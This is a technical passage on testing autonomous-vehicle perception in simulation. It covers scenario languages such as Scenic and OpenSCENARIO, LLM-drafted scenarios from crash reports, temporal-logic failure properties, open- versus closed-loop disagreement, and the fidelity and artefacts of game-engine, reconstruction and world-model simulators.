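The car industry's standard for describing scenarios is OpenSCENARIO, published by the standards body ASAM. It comes in an older XML format and a newer programming language, OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM (2026) lists version 2.2.0 of the language, released on 19 March 2026, as current. The fog and sun ranges would look like this:

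```
fog_density: float with:
    keep(it in [0.0 .. 60.0])
sun_altitude: angle with:
    keep(it in [0deg .. 40deg])
```

This code defines the same ranges as the Scenic program but attaches no probabilities to them. If several values satisfy the constraints, the choice between them is "arbitrary" according to ASAM's language reference, and a tool may randomise it but need not. The standard defines a scenario's meaning by specifying which recorded runs count as instances of it. ASAM's *7.6 Semantics*, from version 2.0.0, does not specify how a tool should choose the next step of a run.

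According to ASAM's *Introduction* (2026), version 2.2.0 still has no built-in distribution functions. ASAM's *Annex C* shows how to attach a normal or Poisson distribution written in another language such as C++. The older XML format does let a tester define random distributions, with a number of runs and a random seed. Tool vendors have added their own support for distributions. For example, Foretellix's language tools offer weighted choices and normal and uniform distributions, as described in its *Defining constraints*.

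Scenic and Foretellix's tools use the word "soft" differently. A soft requirement in Scenic applies with a stated probability, whereas a soft constraint in Foretellix's tools always applies unless it conflicts with a hard constraint or a later soft one. Standard OpenSCENARIO DSL has only hard constraints and defaults, and a default holds until another line overrides it.

Two tools can therefore run the same OpenSCENARIO file correctly and report very different failure rates. A counterexample from either tool is equally good, but a tester who reports a rate also has to name the tool, its version, the seed and any added distribution function. Support for the language in open-source simulators is also patchy. *Compiling OpenSCENARIO 2.1 for Scenario-Based Testing in CARLA* (Gamage and Gamage, 2026) blames outdated parsers for its limited use in CARLA and proposes a new compiler. Scenic is the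 easier choice for a perception search that needs probabilities, and OpenSCENARIO DSL makes sense if a company's other tests and suppliers already use it.

### Ready-made programs and programs written by language models

A tester doesn't have to write every program from scratch. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) published *ScenicRules*, a benchmark of 227 Scenic scenarios with 19 driving objectives ranked by priority. For the 200 common scenarios, they wrote a program generator that combines manoeuvres and positions of road users. With up to three other road users, it can produce over a million combinations, so they picked a small representative set. In one configuration, 100 programs represent 3,232 possible ones, and each omitted program differs from its nearest representative in at most two of seven attributes. The attributes don't include weather or light, so anyone testing perception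 would have to add them.

The researchers ran falsification on two driving agents, a rule-based planner and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. Between 77% and 99% of the runs were counterexamples, meaning they broke at least one rule. The rules include keeping to the middle of the lane and driving smoothly, so these percentages are not crash rates.

The other 27 scenarios are near-accidents taken from collision reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles publishes. The researchers gave a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, one-paragraph summaries of the reports, an outline of how a Scenic program is built, and a few examples. The model wrote each program in about 30 seconds, and people usually had to make only minor corrections. Violations were more severe on these scenarios than on the common ones in three of four comparisons, and milder in the fourth, in which the learned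 policy met pedestrians and cyclists.

In *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026) checked their programs more thoroughly. They used crash reports from the US road safety agency NHTSA, which contain a written summary and a sketch. The language model, GPT-4o mini, filled in a form with a fixed vocabulary for weather, road, vehicles and the traffic rule that someone broke. In response to a second prompt, it checked every entry against the report. A template, rather than the model, then turned the form into a Scenic program, with default values for missing details.

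The researchers compared the forms with ones people had prepared. All the entries for surroundings and road layout were correct, as were 98% of those for the vehicles' movements and 97% for the broken rule. The researchers then ran 2,000 variations in CARLA with Autoware driving, and the intended violations, such as running a red light, occurred consistently.

The comparison with human work is the strongest of these checks, because a model that misreads a sketch may misread it again when checking its own answer. But the comparison covers only the form, which records the time of day as daytime, nighttime or not mentioned. The template then turns daytime into noon and nighttime into 10 pm. If a driver ran a stop sign at 7 am with the sun in their eyes, the form would correctly record sunny weather and daytime, but the simulation would take place under a midday sun. It would lose the detail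 that mattered most for perception, and the accuracy score would still be 100%. Anyone who uses such programs should compare both the extracted facts and the finished scenes with the original report.

### How programs go wrong

A missing parameter is the hardest error to notice. If something varies without being logged, the error table will contain pairs of rows with nearly the same fog, sun, branch and paint but opposite outcomes. Scenic's defaults often cause this unlogged variation. In the library that Fremont and colleagues wrote for the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, a car gets a random model and colour unless the program sets them. If the missing parameter never varies, like the dry road in the running example, the results contain no sign of it, and testers discover it only when the real car fails in a way that no setting in the program can reproduce.

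Parameters that are correlated in reality can be independent in the program. The stop-sign program draws fog and sun independently, although fog often clears as the sun climbs. Without the soft requirement, a sixth of its scenes would have fog above 40 under a sun higher than 20 degrees. A tester can find this mistake by looking at the images of the counterexamples, or by plotting the drawn values of two parameters against each other and comparing the plot with weather records. One fix is to write `fog = Range(0, 60 - sun)`, which lowers the limit on fog as the sun rises. An ordinary `if` won't work, because Scenic allows an `if` to depend on a random value only inside behaviours.

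Another fix is `require fog < 40 or sun < 20`, but this also raises the share of scenes with the sun below 20 degrees from 50% to 60%. The opposite error is to define a random value once and use it twice. If two branches share one variable for their offset, they always hang at the same offset, and plotting one offset against the other gives a straight line.

A failure rate measured over uniform ranges can change when the ranges change, even if the car does not, so it is not an estimate of how often the car would fail on real roads. In the earlier example, in which the car fails above a fog density of 45, widening the range from 0–60 to 0–90 doubles the rate from 25% to 50%. Ito and Azumi saw the same effect in Autoware, a full driving system. When they placed another vehicle at random along the whole approach to a blind junction, 10 of 25 runs produced a dangerously close encounter. When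 they confined the vehicle to a band near the junction and released it as the car approached, 20 of 25 runs did. They made the change to find more dangerous scenes per hour of computing, and the higher rate does not mean that Autoware drove any worse.

Finally, the simulator may be unable to render what the program specifies. *Grand Theft Auto V* offers 14 fixed types of weather, so it cannot show a fog density of 37%. In CARLA, if nobody writes the interface code for the stop-sign program, Scenic will still draw and log a fog density for every run, but the images will show whatever weather is set in CARLA itself. The satisfaction value then does not depend on the logged fog, so the results look the same as those of a network that handles fog well. The tester can check for this problem before the search starts by rendering the scene at fog densities of 0 and 60, with every other parameter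 fixed, and comparing the images.

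## Defining what counts as a failure

The scenario program determines which scenes the search covers, but not which runs count as failures. Suppose fog keeps the network from detecting the stop sign until the car is 30 metres away, and the car then stops in time on a dry road. The run violates the requirement "the network detects the sign from at least 40 metres", which is a perception-level property because it concerns the network's output. The run still meets the requirement "the car stops before the line", which is a system-level property because it concerns what the car does.

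A perception-level property needs only an open-loop test, and a violation can be attributed directly to the network, but the property's threshold is hard to justify. At 30 mph, detection at 40 metres is early enough on dry asphalt, where the car needs 25.8 metres to stop, but too late on wet asphalt, where it needs 50.7. The stopping-distance formula gives exactly 40 metres at a friction coefficient of 0.35, so a 40-metre limit is too lax on any road more slippery than that. The limit also depends on the planner. The formula assumes emergency braking, at about 7 m/s² on dry asphalt. If the planner brakes at 3.4 m/s² instead, the car needs 39.9 metres to stop even on dry asphalt.

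### From a sentence to a number

Temporal logic is a notation for requirements about how things change over time. The version most used for vehicles, signal temporal logic, works on measured quantities such as speed and distance. Its two main operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). In one set of tests, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, required the centre of the test car to stay at least 5 metres from the centre of every other vehicle. For one other vehicle at distance d, this is

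G (d(t) − 5 ≥ 0)

Testers at GoMentum Station, a proving ground in California, used a property of the same form with a limit of 2.5 metres from a pedestrian.

The satisfaction value follows from a few rules, which Chang and colleagues set out. A condition of the form f ≥ 0 has the value f at each moment. "Always" takes the minimum over time and "eventually" the maximum. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. For a short trace with invented distances:

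| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance d (m) | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| d − 5 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

The minimum is 0.8, so the run passes with 0.8 metres to spare. If the distance at 3 seconds were 4.6 metres, the value would be −0.4 and the run would be a counterexample. A real monitor needs much finer time steps, since a car at 30 mph covers 13 metres in a second. The value doesn't reflect duration, so a car that is too close for one time step scores the same as one that stays that close for ten seconds. Chang and colleagues therefore also tried adding up the clearance violations over the run.

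For the stop sign, let x be the distance from the bumper to the line and v the speed. The car must never cross the line during the test and must at some point stand still within 3 metres of it:

G (x ≥ 0) and F (v ≤ 0.1 and x ≤ 3)

This correctly identifies failures but guides a search badly. The term 0.1 − v can never exceed 0.1, so no passing run can score higher than that. The usual fix is to divide each quantity by its typical range before combining them. Even then, a planner that aims to stop one metre before the line will do so whether the network detects the sign at 90 metres or at 40, so both runs score the same although the second is much closer to failing. A search therefore works better if it uses the system-level property to decide whether a run failed and a margin, such as the detection distance minus the stopping distance, to choose where to sample next.

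### A perception-level property in use

Vassilev and colleagues judged perception by a property of this kind. They ran five detectors (YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR) on camera images from CARLA as a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph. All five had been trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so a network trained for driving might do better. They set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five detectors' values. The average had to reach 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, slightly less than the 25.84 metres their formula gives, and not drop below 0.75 after that.

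The first set had 972 scenarios, covering every combination of three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height (3⁵ = 243) with four degrees of occlusion. The second set had 1,056 scenarios, with wider ranges and more obstacles and altered signs. As fog density rose from 0 to 33% and then 67%, YOLOv8's confidence fell at every degree of occlusion. Its confidence varied most in the thickest fog with the lowest sun. In the first set, the lowest sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, so that result reflects night conditions rather than glare.

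Many scenarios passed. These are seven of the eight failures that the researchers describe in detail:

| Scene | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it settles above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, ambulance partly hides sign | about 0 | 13.5 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | about 0 | 12.5 m |
| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | about 0 | 11–12 m |
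| Sun at 10°, heavy rain, 57% fog, tree partly hides sign | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Sun at 10°, 71% fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

A car covers 13.4 metres in a one-second reaction time. In all seven scenes, a car that waited for the confidence to settle would reach the sign at or close to full speed. The ambulance did nearly as much harm on a clear day as in bad weather.

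These are open-loop failures because the detectors never controlled the brakes, and a real car would not have to use this average. If four networks are 90% confident and the fifth misses the sign, the average is 0.72 and the scene fails, even though most of the networks clearly detected the sign. The scene passes if the four are 95% confident, because the average rises to 0.76, but a car that relied on the fifth network would still miss the sign.

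In two runs with a real vehicle under human control, a person stood partly in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the average confidence passed 0.75 at 28 metres, dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, and recovered at 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, it was still about zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres. Both patterns also occurred in simulation, but the researchers call this check qualitative. The runs support the findings on occlusion but do not test those on fog or low sun.

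### When open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree

An open-loop test can find failures that do not affect how the car drives. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them on a real road, and measured how often four detectors missed them at each distance. They then simulated a car whose detections were dropped at those rates. Four of the five attacks hid the sign in 41% to 71% of frames. None made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

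The difference came from the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving system, it starts a track after four detections in a row and deletes it only after six misses in a row. The attacks worked best at long range, and by the time the car had to brake, the tracker was already following the sign. For the attack that hid the sign in 71% of frames, that figure included frames from beyond 20 metres, where the targeted detector rarely or never detected even an unaltered sign. When the researchers redesigned an attack on another detector to work at the distances that matter, it hid the sign in only 62% of frames but caused a violation in all ten runs at 35 mph.

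Open-loop tests can also miss failures. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, tested three networks that steer a car directly from camera images. Open-loop and closed-loop tests disagreed in 45.5% to 63.3% of scenarios, depending on the network, and the open-loop test was always the more optimistic. A small steering error looks harmless in one frame, but in closed loop it moves the car, which changes the next image, and the errors add up. They found no conditions under which the two tests agreed with a probability above 71%. In a replication, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella found that open-loop and closed-loop failures do match if the open-loop test uses accurate labels and similar-looking images from the stretch of road just before the failure. This helps explain a known failure, but a tester still searching for failures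 doesn't yet know where that stretch is.

Some driving systems have no separate detector. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied Alpamayo-1.5, a model that takes camera images and produces a written chain of reasoning and a planned path. A simple classifier could tell from the model's internal data, almost without error (0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect), whether an obstacle stood in the lane. Yet 58.1% of the planned paths ran into the obstacle. In 24 closed-loop scenes, placing a stationary vehicle ahead raised the rate of frontal collisions from about one in four to about four in five, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid them. The planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. This system would therefore count as failing if the test requires the car to stop, but not if it requires only that the information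 about the obstacle be present in the model.

Detection scores and driving scores agree much better on average than in individual scenes. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 lidar detectors in the same driving system and found a correlation of 0.85 between a standard detection score and the driving score over 36 routes. An open-loop score can therefore help choose a detector, but it does not identify the fog density at which the car fails.

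A useful perception requirement for the stop sign has to include the tracker. At 30 mph and 20 frames per second, the car moves 0.67 metres per frame, so it travels about 2.7 metres during four detections in a row. Unless the one-second reaction time already includes this delay, the run of detections must start at least 28.5 metres from the sign on a dry road. From then until the car stops, the network must never miss the sign six times in a row. Open-loop runs can test this requirement with little compute, but the tester should rerun the violations in closed loop to confirm them, along with a sample of the passes, since some of those may also be failures.

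### Ranking several properties

A car must avoid collisions, stop at signs, stay in its lane and reach its destination, and sometimes it cannot do all of these. Many benchmarks combine these requirements into one score. Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. The penalty is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. Under one of its two protocols, each slow-driving infraction also multiplies the score by 0.7. A car that completes the route with two slow-driving infractions therefore scores 0.49, slightly less than the 0.50 for a car that completes it and hits a pedestrian. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight planners. The most cautious one ranked third in open loop but fifth in closed loop, a fall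 the paper attributes to penalties for slow driving and timeouts.

A rulebook avoids such trades by ranking the requirements in a graph. An arrow from one rule to another means that the first matters more, and rules with no path between them are not comparable. Chang and colleagues turn the ranking into a score by giving each rule the weight 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules below it. In their four-rule example, avoiding collisions has a weight of 8, the next rule has 4, and two equally ranked rules at the bottom have 1 each. A collision therefore scores at least 8, which is more than the 6 for breaking all three other rules.

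The default ranking agreed with people's preferences between pairs of driving paths 81% of the time. A typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so there was little room to do better. The wording of a rule also matters. Requiring only the car's centre, instead of its whole body, to stay on the correct side of the road changed the preferred path in 69 comparisons.

Ranking the requirements can also help the search. Viswanadha and colleagues required a car at a crossroads to stay 5 metres from each of five vehicles. When they counted a run as a failure only if it broke all five requirements, VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler found no counterexample. When they kept the requirements separate and ranked them, a different sampler found runs that broke four, or all five when several simulations ran in parallel. Without the ranking, that sampler found runs that broke three,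 or four in parallel. Part of the gain may come from the change of sampler, but keeping the requirements separate lets the search build on runs that break only some of them.

### Properties that mislead

A car that never moves satisfies both "the car never crosses the line" and "the car never hits anything". Chang and colleagues rule this out by requiring the car to eventually reach a target region. For the stop sign, requiring the car to stand still within 3 metres of the line also rules out a parked car, provided that the run has a time limit and the car starts more than 3 metres away.

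**Harmless misdetections trigger the property.** A requirement to detect every object treats a missed parked car 50 metres away in the next lane like a missed car 10 metres ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead computed how hard the car would have to brake or steer because of each error. On two collections of real driving data, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for mattering. For a stationary object at distance R, a car at speed v with reaction time r must brake at

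a = v² / (2(R − v·r))

Assuming a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 30 mph must brake at 2.5 m/s² to stop at a stop sign it first detects 40 metres away, and at 5.6 m/s² if it first detects the sign at 20 metres. Phantom objects need a different measure, because a limit on peak braking can miss them. In one recording, a detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds. The car would never have braked at more than 1.6 m/s² in response, but it would have slowed by 7.2 m/s over the whole period.

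In some runs, no system could have avoided the failure, for example because the parked van pulled away from the sign too late. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) excludes side and rear impacts, and any collision in which the need to brake arose less than v/6 + 0.4 seconds beforehand, where v is the speed in metres per second. At 30 mph that is 2.6 seconds. Most collisions on its routes fell into these groups. Such a filter should use the true positions of objects, because using the network's detections would also exclude collisions caused by late detection.

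**The property depends on data that only the simulator has.** *MoDitector* (2025) measures perception errors by comparing detected boxes with the simulator's record of where everything is. The margin of 40 − 25.8 metres in the running example also needs the exact distance to the sign in every frame. On a real road, testers have to survey the sign's position, record the car's position accurately and label the images, and errors in any of these can change the verdict. The simulator's data are still useful for guiding the search and tracing a failure to its cause, but the pass-or-fail property should use something testers can also measure on a test track, such as how far from the line the bumper stopped.

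## Choosing the simulator

The scenario program sets where the stop sign stands and how thick the fog is, but the simulator determines how they look in the camera frames. The same program can therefore produce a pass in one simulator and a counterexample in another. Simulators make frames in three ways. A game engine renders them from 3D models that artists built, neural reconstruction renders them from a 3D model learned from a recorded drive, and a generative world model generates them with a network trained on driving video. The choice affects which parameters a tester can set, how far the car can stray from a recorded path, and whether the tester knows exactly what each frame contains.

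### Game engines

CARLA runs on a game engine, which stores each object as a mesh of small triangles covered with a texture. For each frame, the engine moves the objects to their current positions, finds the nearest surface behind every pixel, and computes the pixel's colour from the texture, the angle of the light and any shadow. It then blends in fog according to distance and imitates camera effects such as exposure and blur. For lidar, the simulator sends rays into the same geometry and measures how far each one travels before it hits something.

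The tester can set the fog, the sun, the branch and the sign's paint independently and repeat any setting later. Ground truth is exact because the engine placed every object and can label each pixel with the object it shows. The car can also drive anywhere on the map, because the meshes are modeled on every side and don't depend on camera recordings. A single graphics card can render the frames, so much of the cost is in building the streets and objects.

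A parameter may have no physical meaning even if the tester can set it exactly. A fog density of 40 in CARLA is a point on the simulator's scale, not a visibility in metres. To convert it, the tester can render a black panel 40 metres away and read its pixel value. A black surface has J = 0 in the fog formula given earlier, so the value is A·(1 − e^(−βd)). If the panel's value is 140 and the fog's value, A, is 200, then e^(−βd) is 0.3, as in the earlier example with a visibility of 100 metres. Repeating the measurement at another distance shows whether the simulated fog follows the formula.

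The main weakness of game engines is photorealism. Their surfaces tend to be too clean and their streets too uniform, so a network trained on real images may fail because of these differences rather than because of the condition being tested, such as fog.

### Neural reconstruction

A neural radiance field is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render a pixel, a program follows the line of sight from the camera, queries the network at many points along it, and combines the colours, giving less weight to points behind dense ones. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a large number of soft, semi-transparent blobs, which a graphics card can draw much faster. Each blob has its own position, shape, opacity and colour. With the blobs sorted from near to far, the value of a pixel is

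C = Σᵢ cᵢ·αᵢ·(1 − α₁)·(1 − α₂)·…·(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

where cᵢ is the colour of blob i and αᵢ its opacity at that pixel. Suppose a leaf with a green value of 90 and an opacity of 0.6 hangs in front of the opaque red face of the sign, whose green value is 20. The pixel's green value is then 0.6·90 + 0.4·20 = 62. Training renders the scene from each recorded camera position, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the blobs to reduce the difference.

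*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) combines this method with CARLA. The program starts with images from a front camera and the camera's position for each one. It takes the road layout from OpenStreetMap, locates the parked cars with a detector, and builds both into a CARLA scene. It also trains splats on the images, after masking out the sky and the car's own bonnet, and aligns them with CARLA's coordinates. During a test, CARLA moves the car and the splats supply the image from its new position.

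Ground truth in a scene reconstructed from a recording is only as accurate as the recording's labels. When the researchers compared their CARLA scene with the real images, the road areas overlapped by 85% but the parked cars by only 58%. A tester who uses the CARLA positions to decide whether the network missed a car will sometimes blame the network for an error in the reconstruction.

The tester can change only what the reconstruction stores separately. If it stores a vehicle as its own set of blobs, the tester can move or remove that vehicle. But the recording usually shows each vehicle from only a few directions, and Hu, Chang and colleagues (*Making the World React Realistically*, 2026) point out that the unseen sides show artefacts when the traffic moves differently from the recording. Most reconstructions also store brake lights and indicators as part of a vehicle's fixed colours, so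 a car that brakes in the simulation may show no brake lights. When Hu and colleagues made the lights follow each driver's intentions, the system under test drove differently in about a quarter of the scenarios.

Sunlight and shadows are part of the recorded colours too, so the tester cannot lower the sun in an ordinary reconstruction. Fog is easier to add, because the reconstruction provides the distance of each pixel and the tester can apply the fog formula to the finished frame. But the segmentation benchmark showed that artificial fog is a weak guide to real bad weather.

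Quality also drops with distance from the recorded path. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (Basant, Kar and colleagues, 2026) compares NuRec, NVIDIA's splatting simulator, with OmniDreams, the paper's own generative world model, on the same driven paths. Near the recorded path, the two produced similarly realistic video. Farther away, NuRec's score worsened sharply, with the blur, ghosting, missing regions and floating fragments typical of reconstructions. The paper's closed-loop tests count a collision only while the car is within 4 metres of the recorded path, a convention rather than a measured limit. If two recorded drives cover the same street in different lanes, a tester can measure the limit by training the reconstruction on one drive, rendering frames along the other, and comparing the network's detections on the rendered and real frames.

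Reconstruction suits the stop sign test because a car that brakes on a straight road follows the recorded line at a different speed, so its camera needs few views that are missing from the recording. A car that swerves around an obstacle leaves that line within a second or two and then needs views that were not recorded.

For systems that use lidar, the reconstruction has to simulate that sensor too. NeuRAD, an early method for driving scenes, models how a laser beam widens with distance, why some pulses never return, and how the camera exposes each image line by line.

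### Generative world models

OmniDreams starts from a single camera frame. At each step it also receives a text prompt describing the weather and light, and a schematic drawing of the lanes, signs and traffic lights with boxes for other road users. It keeps features of the first frame and of roughly the last second of its own video. It then produces new frames that fit these inputs by denoising random noise in two rounds. The system under test chooses its path from those frames, a separate program moves the car and the boxes, and the cycle repeats.

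The tester enters positions as numbers, so they can put a box exactly where a pedestrian should stand. They describe weather in words, so they can ask for "dense fog" but cannot raise its density in steps from 0 to 60. Waymo's world model (2026) works similarly, with a prompt that changes the weather or time of day and a layout that sets the roads, signals and other road users. *ZYT-World*, by the ZYT AI Team (2026), gives less control over weather because its text input only identifies the camera. Fog has to come from the starting frames, and rain, fog and snow together make up only about 6% of the training clips.

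The generator may not draw exactly what the boxes specify, whereas a game engine does so by construction. ZYT-World's training boxes came from the perception system on the company's own cars, which, its developers note, misses some objects and detects others that aren't there. Some training examples therefore showed objects that had no box, so the generated picture isn't guaranteed to match its boxes. Basant and colleagues describe a related problem with objects that have no box at all. When they edited an unusual object into the first frame, the generated video often showed artefacts. They trained a variant that carries such objects through the video more naturally, but no input records where the object is, so the tester has no ground truth for it.

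World models can still render the scene when the car leaves the recorded path, which is Waymo's main argument for them over splatting. The scenery they add is plausible but invented. ZYT's developers also found that when the car returns to a place that is no longer in the model's limited memory, the place looks different, so they added a module that retrieves earlier frames of it.

Speed depends heavily on the number of cameras. OmniDreams generates 68 frames a second for one camera on a single data-centre graphics processor, but only 12 per camera for a set of four. It reaches 105 with 16 processors. ZYT-World generates 4 frames a second for seven cameras on two processors. In closed loop, step size also matters. The four-camera version of OmniDreams generates 16 frames at once, and the car has to keep to one planned path for those 533 milliseconds. At 30 mph it travels 7.1 metres in that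 time, more than a quarter of its 25.8-metre stopping distance on a dry road. If a car overruns the line by 5 metres, the simulator's delay may be the cause, so the tester should rerun the case with shorter steps.

Companies that build or run driving systems publish little about how their networks respond to generated frames. Waymo's model generates camera and lidar data and can show a tornado or an elephant in the road, but Waymo's announcement of it contains no accuracy figures. Wayve's GAIA-3 has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and renders road signs more sharply, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Baidu launched Apollo World in November 2026 and puts its capacity at about 100,000 simulated kilometres a day. DoNews' *萝卜快跑背后，百度正在训练另一个世界* (2026), a Chinese-language column, lists Baidu's five criteria for a world model: causality, interactivity, physical accuracy,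 persistence and real-time speed. None of these criteria directly measures whether a detector responds to a generated frame as it would to a real one.

### The same network on real and simulated frames

Jannussi and colleagues compared a real street with two simulated versions of it in closed loop. A steering network drove a real car along a 450-metre street in Munich at 20 km/h three times without failure. In the plain CARLA version of the street, the same network failed all three runs before completing a quarter of the route, twice by leaving the road and once by hitting something. With splatted images in the same CARLA scene, it completed all three runs. A tester who had used only plain CARLA would have recorded three failures that did not occur on the real street.

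The result is striking, but the sample is small. By the formula applied earlier to miles, three clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 63%. The comparison probably also favours the splats, since the CARLA scene had the road and the parked cars but not yet the rest of the roadside, and the network might have done better on a more carefully built street. The splatted simulation gave the right verdict but did not reproduce the steering. Its car spent 67% of the drive outside a corridor that the real car never left, by about half a metre on average.

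*FlowSim* (Wu, Marcos-Ramiro and colleagues, 2026) compared the outputs of UniAD, a network that combines detection, mapping and planning, on real and simulated versions of the same frames. The 3,858 real frames came from nuScenes, a public collection of drives. SplatAD reconstructed one simulated version, and DreamForge, an older world model, generated another. UniAD also uses past frames, so the researchers varied whether those were real or simulated. If UniAD's outputs on the real and simulated frames matched perfectly, the box overlap would be 1 and the path difference would be 0.

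| Frames given to UniAD | Overlap of detected boxes | Mean difference in planned path over 3 s | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed current frame, real past frames | 0.75 | 0.31 m | 0.13 s |
| Reconstructed current and past frames | 0.55 | 0.61 m | 0.13 s |
| Generated, 0.5 s after the last real frame | 0.65 | 0.30 m | 92 s |
| Generated, 4 s after the last real frame | 0.36 | 0.99 m | 726 s |

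Rendering one frame changed UniAD's detections noticeably, and rendering its past frames as well doubled the difference in the planned path. A tester who checks a simulator on single frames will therefore underestimate the gap for any network with a memory. Rendering can also affect networks without a memory. TransFuser, which plans from a single moment, produced paths that differed by 0.61 metres on average when it received frames from OmniRe, another reconstruction method.

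These figures measure agreement between results on real and simulated frames, not accuracy. If UniAD misses a pedestrian in the real frame, a good simulator should make it miss the pedestrian in the simulated frame too. The figures also don't apply to newer generators, which are far faster than DreamForge and may be more faithful.

FlowSim predicts the features that a driving system's perception network would compute, instead of generating camera frames, and takes 0.04 to 0.06 seconds per step. Beyond half a second, its results were closer than DreamForge's to those on real frames on every measure. FlowSim can help test a planner, but it cannot find perception failures because the perception network does not run during the test. Its inputs also describe boxes, a map and the car's motion, but not fog or paint. Each driving system needs its own trained version of FlowSim.

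Faster generation can reduce fidelity. The ZYT AI Team ran a fixed object detector on real and generated videos of 249 scenes and scored how well the detections matched, with 1 for a perfect match. Their 40-step denoising model scored 0.71, while the one-step model that makes closed-loop testing practical scored 0.58. If missed and invented detections are about equally common, roughly 42% of the objects detected in the real videos have no match in the generated ones.

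### When the search finds the generator's mistakes

When a network misses a pedestrian in a generated frame, the network may be at fault, or the generator may have drawn a smear that nobody would recognise as a person. Changing the generator can change a detector's score. Basant and colleagues ran the same vehicle detector on frames from successive versions of their model, OmniDreams, and it scored 0.22 on one version and 0.40 on another. They did not include a score on real frames, so the remaining loss relative to real frames is unknown.

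Searching makes the problem of generator artefacts worse. Suppose the generator ruins a pedestrian in 1 of 200 settings, while the network misses a well-drawn pedestrian in 1 of 1,000. Even with uniform random sampling, five of every six failures are then artefacts. An active sampler cannot distinguish the two kinds of failure, because a pedestrian who dissolves in front of the car gives as low a satisfaction value as one the network misses. It therefore moves towards settings in which pedestrians dissolve, and may use its whole budget mapping a defect of the generator.

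Signs are especially vulnerable to distortion by a world model, which compresses video before generating anything and then uses a decoder to turn the result back into images. ZYT's developers tested compression and decoding alone on real video by reading the text in each frame before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical text, their fast decoder scored 0.33 and a decoder with 29 times as many parameters scored 0.47. The score covers all legible text, and the large letters of a nearby stop sign should survive better than small print. Still, a search over faded and defaced signs depends on fine detail, so some of its counterexamples would come from the decoder garbling the sign, not from a fault in the perception system.

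Reconstructions have artefacts too, but these mostly depend on where the camera is relative to the recorded path, so the tester can exclude the affected camera positions. Repairing the artefacts with a generative model, as Basant and colleagues do with OmniDreams, can introduce invented content where the reconstruction has no geometry, according to Hu and colleagues.

### Separating artefacts from perception failures

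Before a search, the tester should measure how often the generator alone causes a miss. A few hundred recorded clips are enough for a first estimate. The tester regenerates each clip from its first frame and its boxes, then runs the network on both versions. If the network finds 95 of 100 pedestrians in the recordings and 88 in the regenerated clips, the generator accounts for about seven misses per hundred pedestrians. A search that reports failures at a similar rate gives no new evidence about the network. The tester should estimate the rate separately for distant pedestrians, night and fog, because a search will concentrate on these settings and an average over easy scenes would hide the generator's errors in them.

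Each candidate counterexample then needs its own checks. A generator's output depends on random noise as well as on the semantic parameters, so the tester can keep the parameters fixed and generate the scene 20 times with different noise. If the network misses the pedestrian in 19 versions, the cause is the parameters or something the generator always gets wrong. If it misses the pedestrian in only two, the original failure probably came from the noise used to generate that image.

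Running other detectors on the same frame, preferably ones trained on different data, helps to show whether a failure comes from the network or from a consistent fault in the generator. If they all find the pedestrian and the system under test doesn't, the fault is probably in that system's perception. If they all miss the pedestrian too, the result is ambiguous, because thick fog could also hide a pedestrian from them on a real road. A person should then look at the frame with the box drawn on it and judge whether a pedestrian is visible there. That person should also see frames from passing runs, without knowing which are which, because anyone who expects an artefact will tend to find one.

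Rebuilding the setting in CARLA provides a further check because a game engine does not share the generator's biases. A failure in both is more credible than a failure in one. But CARLA causes failures of its own, as in the Munich street example, and only a test on a real vehicle, covered later, can show whether a failure is real.

Automatic checks should run inside the loop, before the satisfaction value goes back to the sampler. Otherwise, the search uses up runs on artefacts that the tester later removes from the final list. A run that fails a check should count as invalid, not as a pass or a violation. The tester should review a sample of the invalid runs by hand, because a filter that relies on other detectors will discard many scenes in which real fog would defeat every camera, and these are among the failures the search is meant to find.

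Generators can also make a scene too easy. If the model draws a pedestrian in fog more clearly than a camera would record one, the network passes and the error table doesn't show the problem. The comparison on recorded clips reveals this error if it includes real fog. The network should miss about as many pedestrians in the regenerated clips as in the recordings.

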